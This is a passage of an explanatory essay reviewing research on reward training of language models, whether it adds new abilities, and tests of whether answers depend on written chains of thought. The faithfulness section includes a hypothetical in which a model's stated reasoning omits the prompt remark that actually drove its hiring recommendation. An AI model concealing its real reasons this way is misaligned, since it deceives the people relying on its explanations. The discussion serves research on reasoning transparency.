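Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) report the most surprising success in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained a network to memorise the links in a single graph of up to 50,000 points. They also trained it to find paths on three quarters of the graph's arms. Given only the end point of one of the other arms, the network could then predict the first step, in some cases with 100% accuracy. This worked even when the path training scored only that first step, the token that had seemed impossible to learn.

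The network seems to have chosen the first step without tracing the arm. While memorising the links, it gave points on the same arm similar internal representations, so it could pick the first step whose representation was most similar to the goal's. According to the paper, nobody yet knows why training produces this arrangement when a plain list of links would fit the data equally well.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the path-star problem would also affect tasks like writing a novel, where the author has to plan the backstory before writing the conflict it explains. They did not test this, and the later results make it less likely, because ordinary text contains problems of many lengths and often some explanation. Premise 6 is still false in general, because next-token training can miss a simple procedure if the text leaves out the steps and contains only the hardest version of the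 task. Reward training is another source of worked steps, because the model writes them itself.

### How reward training works

A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Training on a question such as 17 × 24 goes like this:

1. The model writes several complete answers, usually with a chain of thought. Sampling makes them differ.
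2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward, for example 1 if it is 408 and 0 otherwise.
3. The method compares each reward with the others in the group.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.
5. The process repeats with new questions and the adjusted model.

The comparison in step 3 gives each answer *i* an advantage, where *r* is the reward:

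$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose one of four answers is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. If two of the four were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −1. A correct answer therefore has more influence when correct answers are rare.

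Leaving out some safeguards that limit the size of each change, the weights then move in this direction:

$$\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

*πθ*(*yᵢ* | *x*) is the probability that the model with weights *θ* gives to answer *yᵢ* for question *x*, and ∇ is the direction of weight change that raises the quantity after it fastest. By the chain rule, an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Training therefore makes a pointless remark more probable when it appears in a correct solution, and a good step less probable when it appears in a failed one. Training favors the useful steps only over many samples, because they occur more often in answers that succeed.

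If the model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. Reward training therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

The idea is older than today's reasoning models. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a method that has a model write solutions, discards those with wrong answers, trains the model on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss, and repeats. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, brought the approach to wide attention. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO, and its answers grew much longer during training.

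The largest developers publish few details of their current training methods, but the basic method in open research has changed little. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), for example, trained on 256 questions at a time and sampled eight answers to each. After the first 500 steps, they replaced questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. They also left out the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. In March 2026, Jelassi and colleagues still described the standard method as giving each complete answer one score, usually by running tests on a program or comparing a mathematical result with the known one.

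### Why reward training succeeds where prediction stalls

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied the two kinds of training on a task simple enough to analyse completely. The model receives a string of random bits and has to give their parity, which here covers all the bits. The training data comes in two formats. For the bits 1 0 1 1, they look like this, with 1 for odd and 0 for even:

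| Format | Text after the bits |
|---|---|
| Short | 1 |
| Long | 1 1 0 1 |

The long format gives the running parity after each bit, and its last token is the answer. Each step is easy to learn because it depends only on the previous result and one new bit. The short format is extremely hard to learn from. A rule that ignores even one bit is right only half the time, so accuracy doesn't improve as the network gets closer to the solution. A small transformer could represent the solution, but finding it by training seems to require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of bits.

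In the main experiment, the researchers used 50 bits and wrote a quarter of the examples in the long format. After about ten million examples of next-token training, the model still did no better than guessing under greedy decoding, and it usually gave short answers. They then switched to GRPO, rewarding the correct final token. Accuracy rose to 100% almost immediately, and the answers grew from one token to 50. In separate tests with 25 bits, next-token training alone was enough if at least about a third of the examples were long.

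#### Why greedy decoding fails below a third

The model had learned the long calculation before reward training began. With ordinary sampling, 25% of its answers were long and correct, the same share as in the data. The other 75% were guesses, and half of those were right, so its overall accuracy was 62.5%.

Greedy decoding hides this ability. In the long format the first token is always the same as the first bit, while in the short format it is a guess, which matches the first bit half the time. So the first token matches the first bit with a probability of 62.5%, and greedy decoding chooses it. The model now has to continue or stop. If *p* is the share of long examples, the probability of continuing is

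$$\frac{p}{p+\frac{1-p}{2}}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

With *p* at 25%, the probability of continuing is 40%, so greedy decoding stops. Its answer is a copy of the first bit, which is right half the time. The probability of continuing passes 50% when *p* passes one third, which explains the threshold. Sampling is right 62.5% of the time here, compared with 50% for choosing the most probable token, although gpm's comment treats the two methods as roughly the same.

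#### Why the answers grow longer

Long answers are always correct and short ones are correct half the time, so if STaR keeps only the correct answers, it discards half of the short ones and none of the long ones. Each round again raises the share of long answers from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which doubles the odds of a long answer. Starting at 25%, the share rises to 40%, then 57%, then 73%. It passes a third after one round, and greedy decoding then also writes the long calculation. If only 1% of the examples were long, passing a third would take six rounds.

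GRPO has the same effect through a different mechanism. Long answers score above the group's mean on average and short ones score below it, so training makes the long ones more probable.

Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simpler model made of linear predictors, with STaR and a check on the whole chain as the reward training. Next-token training alone fails under greedy decoding if fewer than a third of the examples are long. Adding reward training makes the total amount of training polynomial in the number of bits, provided the long examples are not exponentially rare.

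This explanation for long chains of thought differs from the one based on the limits of a single forward pass. The network could represent parity without written steps, but its answers still grow longer because training has found a reliable method only in the long format. When the researchers started reward training before the model had learned the running parities, the answers could grow longer and still be wrong.

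#### Multiplication and school mathematics

Parity is an unusually clean case, so the researchers also tried multiplication. With five-digit numbers and a quarter of the examples in the long format, next-token training left greedy accuracy near zero, and reward training then raised it quickly. With seven-digit numbers and a tenth of the examples in that format, the model never learned the long calculation, so reward training could not strengthen it.

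They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, keeping the chain of thought in only 5% of the examples. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on all the chains. GRPO quickly closed the gap and then raised accuracy further, while the answers became longer and less like the fine-tuning examples. The researchers think the model was then drawing on its original pre-training, which is plausible, but the simple mechanism doesn't explain this later improvement.

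In the parity task, the running calculation was already in the training data, and reward training made it more common. Researchers disagree about whether reward training does more than that in large models. The result is encouraging for premise 6 because the two kinds of training together can find a model that neither would easily find alone, provided that the data contain some worked examples and next-token training has taught the model to follow them.

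### Whether the model is still predicting

Reward training checks only the model's final answer to 17 × 24 against the correct one, with no reference text to determine each next token. The model might begin with 17 × 20, 20 × 24 or a remark about the question.

STaR is a borderline case between next-token training and reward training. It uses the ordinary next-token loss, so every token has a reference, but the model generated the reference text itself. One could say that the model learns to predict its own successful answers, which fits gpm's view that later training only changes the distribution a model approximates.

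GRPO fits this description less well, because it also lowers the probability of failed answers without providing any text for the model to match instead. With a KL penalty, the objective still has a single best distribution, the reward-weighted one. Without the penalty, as in the recipe of Dong and colleagues, every distribution that always gives correct answers is equally good, so the objective doesn't specify which one the model should approximate.

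Reward training can also make a model worse at predicting text. Jelassi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with rewards for working programs. The model passed more tests, but its log loss on real solutions rose well above the starting model's. A model can improve at both, however. The researchers' own method has the model write short continuations and rewards it when they resemble the real text overall, without checking whether the program works. This method matched the accuracy of reward training and also lowered the log loss.

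Rewards can also train a model to predict the next token of real text. In a method called reinforcement pre-training, Dong and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model write a chain of thought about how a mathematical text would continue, then guess the next token. The model earned a reward if its guess matched the real token, but its chain of thought had no reference text to match. On the hardest tokens, the original model was right 20% of the time when it answered directly and 1% when it reasoned first. After training, it was right 24% of the time with reasoning.

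## Whether reward training adds new abilities

Reward training can raise a model's score by making it more likely to produce solutions it already finds occasionally. It might also let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. In the parity task, it only made existing solutions more likely. Kelsey Piper and her commenter disagreed about whether it does more in large models. Piper credited later training with almost all of the intelligent behaviour, while the commenter thought the base model already held almost all the information.

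### Giving a model many attempts

If a model solves 10% of a set of problems before training and 20% afterwards, it may have learned to solve new problems or become more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. To distinguish these, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem and report pass@k, the share of problems it solves in at least one of *k* attempts.

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

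$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reward training raises that 1% to 50%, the chance of success rises by 49 points for one attempt but by only 8 points for 256. If training had instead raised the rate from one in a billion to 50%, the chance for 256 attempts would have gone from nearly zero to nearly 100%. So a large gain at one attempt that disappears at 256 suggests that the base model could already produce the solutions.

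In practice, researchers draw a larger number *n* of attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of *k* would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For example, if one of four attempts is correct, a random pair of those attempts includes it half the time. The score is the average of this fraction over all the problems.

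### Where the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested open models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, before and after reward training. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and LLaMA-3.1-8B, and reward training was applied directly to the base models. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

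The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those problems and no others. The pattern was nearly the same in a sample of programming problems, where the base model solved 19 of the 20 problems that the trained model solved.

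Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed its progress. These are the percentages solved on problems that they kept out of the training data:

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain with one attempt came in the first 150 training steps, which hardly changed the score with 256 attempts. The next 300 steps raised the one-attempt score by three points but lowered the 256-attempt score by more than four. Less varied answers are a likely reason for the drop, but probably not the only one. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still scored lower than the base model with many attempts.

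The evidence that reward training failed to add solutions is stronger than the evidence that it removed them. When the researchers compared six training methods on the same problems, three scored slightly higher than the base model with 256 attempts per problem.

They also argue that the base model could have written the trained model's answers. They measured perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the average log loss per token, and found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, similar to the base model's own more typical answers. They tested only two problems, though, and averaging can hide a single very unlikely token. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one decisive token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

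Yue and colleagues conclude that current reward training selects among solutions the base model can already produce. Distillation, which trains a model on chains of thought written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts.

Distillation trains a model to imitate text, using the ordinary next-token loss. In this comparison it added solutions, while reward training mostly made existing ones more likely. However, DeepSeek-R1 had also gone through reward training, on a far larger model. We can't tell from this experiment whether the solutions DeepSeek-R1 passed on came from its base model or from its reward training.

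### Borrowing the trained model's choices

If reward training mostly makes existing solutions more likely, changing how the base model writes should produce much of the gain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared the trained and base models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reward training raised the share solved in one attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model's answers were twice as long and typically opened with "Alright, I have this problem". They contained "Wait" about 5.7 times each, compared with 0.3 times for the base model.

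The researchers then ran the two models side by side and compared their most probable next tokens at each position. Where these matched, the base model sampled a token as usual. Where they differed, the researchers used the trained model's token. The models differed at only about 4% of positions, but the combination solved 18.4% of the problems, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

Other changes to the base model's writing recovered less:

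| How the answer was written | Solved in one attempt (%) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | – |
| Power sampling at selected positions | 9.8 | None |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token where the two models differed | 14.7 | 51% |
| Trained model's token where the two models differed | 18.4 | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 100% |

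Starting with the word "Alright", which has no mathematical content, produced a third of the improvement. Perhaps it makes the base model continue as people do when they work through a problem at length. The exact share is uncertain because the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, and starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

The later tokens mattered more than the "Alright" opening, adding another 5.2 points to what the opening achieved alone. Replacing them with the base model's own top token removed most of that gain. The combination's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% means about 250 borrowed tokens per answer. In the successful answers that the researchers examined, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, but some were clearly useful. In one answer, the borrowed token "Wait" came right after 404 and 405 were added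 to get 809, and the base model then checked for double counting.

Adding such words by a fixed rule did not work. One rule, which forced "Wait" after certain formulas, lowered the score to 4.5%. With another rule, all 282 answers with six or more forced insertions were wrong, although the trained model uses the word nearly that often. The benefit seems to depend on pausing in the right places, which the base model doesn't do reliably by itself.

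Power sampling, which favours whole answers to which the base model assigns high probability, gave no consistent gain on AIME. On the easier MATH-500 problems, it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain for three pairs of models, while borrowed tokens recovered 87% or more. Power sampling's earlier successes came mostly from such easier tests. For example, *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reached 75.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewriting mainly where the model was uncertain.

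These results are evidence against the idea that reward training only sharpens the base model's distribution. They don't refute it, because practical samplers don't closely approximate the power distribution. On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling also raised from 12% to 22% the share of answers that never reached a conclusion, so part of the failure comes from the sampler.

When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination solved 67.5%. Choosing at random between the two models for each whole answer gave only 61.5%, so the advantage came from combining them within an answer. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not quite.

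The trained model's choices can therefore be useful on problems it rarely solves on its own, perhaps because its own answers are too similar. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that reward training created solutions the base model could not have written. Combining the two models makes a third system, and 256 attempts don't show everything a model can write.

### Problems that every attempt fails

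Reward training might stay close to what a model can already do because GRPO only compares the attempts in a group with one another. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from that problem, not even which attempt came closest to a solution.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer, but at 0.01% fewer than one group in a thousand does. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), Foster and colleagues also showed theoretically in 2025 that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already assigns enough probability to good answers.

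The limit is not strict for any single problem, because the model uses the same weights for all of them, and a success on one can teach it something that helps on another. An experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how few successes may be enough. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applying the first and then the second turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. The models mastered each operation separately but had never practised combining them.

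Before reward training, none of the models solved any of 150 test problems that required a combination, even with 64 attempts each. Qu then applied the same reward training to all three. In another version of the experiment, the models first saw 100 worked combinations. These are the percentages solved in one attempt:

| Model | No worked combinations: before | After rewards | 100 worked combinations: before | After rewards |
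|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 48 | 55 | 98 |

Performing both operations perfectly was not enough for the Qwen models. Gemma succeeded, but Qu found traces of the ability before reward training, when Gemma solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. A test with no successes doesn't distinguish a zero probability of success from a very small one, and that difference may determine whether reward training works.

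The worked examples suggest a remedy, which is to show the model a few solutions to problems at the edge of its ability and then use rewards. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, turned this into a training method:

1. Give the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how many it needs.
2. Choose ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve within 256.
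3. Train the model briefly on solutions to these 20 problems written by a teacher model.
4. Apply GRPO to a range of problems that includes difficult ones but still produces enough successes.
5. Repeat with the improved model, for three rounds in all.

They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The new training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts, counting each problem once per model. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 others they had solved before.

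This is good evidence that a training process with rewards can help a model solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts. It is weaker evidence that the rewards themselves caused the gain, because the missing ideas may have come from the teacher's solutions, as in distillation. Some of the starting scores are surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved only 20% of the MATH-500 problems in one attempt, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for the base version of that model. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary reward training raised pass@256 on all three tests, and it did better than Cai and colleagues' method on two of them.

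### Combining known skills

Most new solutions in mathematics combine familiar steps, so a model could gain an ability without learning a new basic skill. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with functions that transform strings. For example, reversing a string and then doubling each letter turns "abc" into "ccbbaa". The model first learned the individual functions. Reward training on pairs of functions then taught it to work out pairs it had never seen, as well as longer combinations. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

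In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues add that rewards for the single functions alone did not teach the model to combine them. Several other experiments had similar results. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems, models often scored above 69% on separate skills after reward training but mostly failed problems that needed two at once. Their scores stayed near zero on most problems that required a different kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practising operations on data structures one at a time was not enough to teach models to combine them.

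Training on combined problems also helps larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing mathematics problems in pairs and used them for reward training. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-weight model trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% after reward training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-weight model, the scores were 78% and 58%. These are average scores, so they don't show whether the models could already find the solutions occasionally before training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied the number game Countdown and found that what models learned through reward training carried over to larger puzzles and to arrangements of operations they had not seen in training.

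In such experiments, it is hard to know whether a large model's pre-training data already contained similar combinations. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on strings and rewriting rules. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". The pre-training text contained only single steps of this kind. In reward training, the model had to reduce a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens, and solving the harder problems one step at a time would have exceeded that limit.

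The pre-trained model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" directly, and it used them on new problems too. Nobody had shown the model these shortcuts, and the reward checked only the format and the final letter.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model only on its own successful answers, as in STaR. This copy improved faster at first and then stalled, because it learned invalid steps that happened to appear in successful answers. GRPO makes such steps less probable if they are more common in failed answers. The pre-training text also affected the results. Shortcuts became common only if it contained several simplifying steps in a row. The same number of isolated steps did not have this effect.

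The researchers got a similar result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. The model first learned from demonstrations to remove one element at a time. On 160 problems too long for that method, it had rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts, but after GRPO it solved 57 within 16 attempts. One of its shortcuts was to replace "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, which is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false. The demonstrations had not included this shortcut, and the reward training had not required it.

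This is the clearest evidence that rewards alone can teach a model to reach solutions it couldn't reach before. The length limit partly explains the result, since the original model might have solved many of the problems one step at a time if it had more room. Still, people also learn mathematics by compressing several steps into one, and a solution that fits within the limit is more useful than one that exceeds it.

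In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) came to a more cautious conclusion. Their problems were sequences of additions and multiplications in a small number system with unfamiliar symbols. Some required finding the result from the starting number, and others the starting number from the result. They trained one version of a small Qwen model to work forwards, one to work backwards, and one to work in either direction at random. Before reward training, all three solved about 80% of short problems.

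Reward training on longer problems then took the version that knew both methods above 95%, because it taught that version which method suited each problem. The version that could only work forwards levelled off at about 60% and the one that could only work backwards at about 50%, and neither discovered the method it lacked. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count better chaining of steps as an improvement of an existing method, while Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill, so they disagree partly about words. But a model that never tries to work backwards gets no reward to learn from, just like a model whose attempts all fail.

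Much longer training might still achieve more. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and other tasks, and reported gains of 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. The researchers periodically reset the reference model used in the KL penalty, which let the trained model move further from its starting point. The reported gains don't show whether the base model could have found the same answers with many attempts. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, a related paper, *ProRL*, argues that prolonged training let the model solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve even with many attempts. That conflicts with Yue and colleagues' finding that performance at 256 attempts declined as training went on, but the two groups used different models, tasks and methods.

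### What pass@k can and cannot measure

At large *k*, lucky guesses become a problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone picking numbers at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A base model's guesses are more varied than a trained model's, so luck could help it catch up.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems they checked and for five of the six AIME problems. The base models also caught up in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests and guessing hardly ever works. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain the whole effect, although they may account for some of it on AIME.

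Whether a solution counts as "reachable" also depends on the number of attempts and the sampling method. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution, and pass@k would approach 100% for every model. The measure is informative only because researchers stop at a few hundred or a thousand attempts. Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability at each step, which makes some texts impossible to produce.

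The value of many attempts depends on whether something can pick out a correct one. Lean can check formal proofs, so a base model that succeeds on 1% of attempts may be good enough there. Without such a check, one correct answer among 256 is of little use, so a higher success rate on a single attempt is a real improvement regardless of how the model does with 256.

The models in these experiments also have at most about 32 billion weights, and most have 8 billion or fewer. The strongest models of 2026 are far larger. A larger base model should have more skills that reward training could combine, and it may occasionally solve harder problems, which gives reward training correct answers to reinforce. But it may also already be able to produce more of the solutions, which would leave less for reward training to add. The experiments on small models don't determine which effect is bigger.

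### "Just changes the distribution"

gpm's statement that later training "just changes the probability distribution" is true by definition. A language model turns text into next-token probabilities, so any training that affects its output changes those probabilities. The same is true of pre-training, which starts from a network that gives a meaningless distribution over tokens. Nobody would conclude that pre-training adds nothing.

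Experiments have to settle how much the distribution changes, where it changes and what follows. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the most probable token changed at about one position in 25, and the share of problems solved nearly doubled. For small models and ordinary reward training, Piper's commenter seems closer to the truth than Piper, because the base model usually finds the same solutions if it gets enough attempts. That view fits less well with the shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed.

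Small changes in the probability of each choice can also add up to a large change in how often a model finds a solution. Suppose a solution depends on ten choices, and the base model makes each correctly 20% of the time. It will find the solution about once in 10 million attempts, too rarely for any practical test to detect. If training raises each probability to 80%, the model succeeds in about 11% of attempts. Since each correct choice was already fairly likely, one could say that training only selected among things the model already did, but one could equally say that it made an unreachable solution reachable.

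## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, but the answer may not depend on it. The model could settle on an answer while processing the question and then write steps that make no difference. Erasing the whole chain shows whether the answer depended on it at all. Finding out which steps mattered, and when the answer became fixed, requires finer tests.

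Researchers use "faithfulness" for two different properties. One is reliance, which is how much the answer causally depends on the content of the chain. The other is disclosure, which is how fully the factors that determined the answer appear in the chain.

Suppose a model has to choose between two job applicants, and the prompt mentions that the manager went to school with the second. The model lists three weaknesses of the first applicant and recommends the second. It would not have listed the weaknesses without the remark about the school, and it would have recommended the first applicant if it had not listed them. The answer depends on the written steps, even though they don't mention the remark that led to them.

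Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it writes "I remember that it is Canberra" before answering "Canberra". The sentence accurately discloses that the model recalled the fact, but the answer doesn't rely on the sentence, because the model would have given the same answer without writing it.

The same chain can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) took chains that counted as unfaithful because they left out a hint in the prompt, and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain counted as faithful under this second test. *RFEval* (2026) also tests causal influence separately from whether the text is consistent with itself. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how strongly each step depends on earlier text and compared this with the earlier steps that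 the text presents as its support. Mismatches were only weakly or inconsistently linked to wrong answers, so accuracy is a poor guide to either property.

### The original tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several tests that researchers still use to measure how much a model's answer relies on its written steps. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a chatbot with 175 billion weights. They then cut its chain of thought short and asked for an answer, planted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the beginning, or replaced the whole chain with dots.

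In one question, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population owns at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in its written steps to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not one of the answer choices, and chose 4.67%.

The results varied greatly between tasks. The last two columns give the approximate chance that the intervention changed the answer, averaged over different places in the chain:

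| Task | Accuracy without a chain (%) | Accuracy with a chain (%) | Changed by cutting (%) | Changed by a mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 44 | 52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 12 | 23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 2 | 7 |

On LogiQA, the written steps often changed the model's answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can rely on its steps without benefiting much from them. Rewording the steps made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that their exact wording carries hidden information. Replacing the steps with dots gave no improvement in accuracy over answering without any steps.

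On seven of the eight tasks, writing a chain changed the answer of a 13-billion-weight model more often than that of the 175-billion-weight model. On addition problems, models also relied less on the chain when they were larger or the sums were easier.

These chains averaged four sentences. Current reasoning models write hundreds of steps and often go back over them, so they may correct a planted mistake or rewrite a deleted step. That makes an unchanged answer hard to interpret:

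| Intervention | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the chain early | The missing part mattered | The model had settled, or could finish the work in one pass |
| Insert an error | Later steps built on the error | The model ignored the error or corrected it |
| Paraphrase | The wording mattered | The content was probably enough |
| Remove a step and continue | The step affected what followed | The step was unnecessary, or the model wrote it again |

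*LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for the early-stopping test. For a question *q*, an answer *a* and a chain of steps *r*₁ to *rₙ*, the score of step *i* is

$$s_i=\ln p(a\mid q,r_1\ldots r_n)-\ln p(a\mid q,r_1\ldots r_{i-1})$$

If the full chain gives the answer a probability of 90% and the part before step *i* gives it 30%, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score near zero means the earlier text already made the answer about as likely as the full chain does. The method avoids inserting an unnatural step, although telling the model to answer mid-chain is also unusual.

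### Errors in easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied how often a planted error reaches the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, they changed a number or an operation. Elsewhere they inserted misleading text, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right. These are the percentages of continuations that ended in a wrong answer:

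| Model | GSM8K | MMLU (mostly knowledge) | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma's original accuracy on the three sets was 87%, 75% and 58%, so errors in the written steps led to wrong answers more often on the sets where it was less accurate. The type of error doesn't explain this pattern. Misleading text on GSM8K raised Gemma's rate only to 6.5%, while altered numbers in a harder arithmetic task led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. The rates in the last column are probably too high, though, because they rely on automatic labels. In a random sample, two human annotators put Gemma's rate on BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. That was still higher than the 15% they found on MMLU.

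A question can be difficult because it requires calculation or because it requires knowledge the model may lack. Within MMLU, the rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on a subject called "global facts", which requires knowledge more than calculation. A model that is unsure of a fact may follow a confidently worded false statement, so the arithmetic task is better evidence that the model was calculating from what it had written.

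A model can do without one particular sentence of its reasoning and still need a chain. Jia and Mu's conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks therefore goes too far for GSM8K. After the altered step, Gemma could still write more steps, including the correct calculation. Without any chain, the models in Kurtulush's tests did far worse on GSM8K.

The position of the error also mattered. Across the three sets, Gemma's answers were wrong after 33.5% of early errors and 22.5% of late ones. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also corrupted single steps and found that the steps' influence peaked at a certain point in the chain. After a late error, less text remains that could build on it, and the chain may already contain the answer.

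### Larger models and longer tasks

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, found that larger models relied more on their chains in a task that resembles the five cups, even though they might be able to answer more questions directly. In this task, four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model writes their contents after each swap.

Suppose the correct row after one swap is B A C D. Xin replaced it with another possible row, such as D A C B. If the next move swaps the second and third boxes, a model that relies on the written row will write D C A B, and one that has tracked the boxes independently will write B C A D.

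The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion weights, followed the altered row to the end in 16% to 18% of cases, and the models with 14 billion weights did so in 97% to 100%. Gemma and Llama models showed the same trend. Models returned to the correct rows at most 6% of the time.

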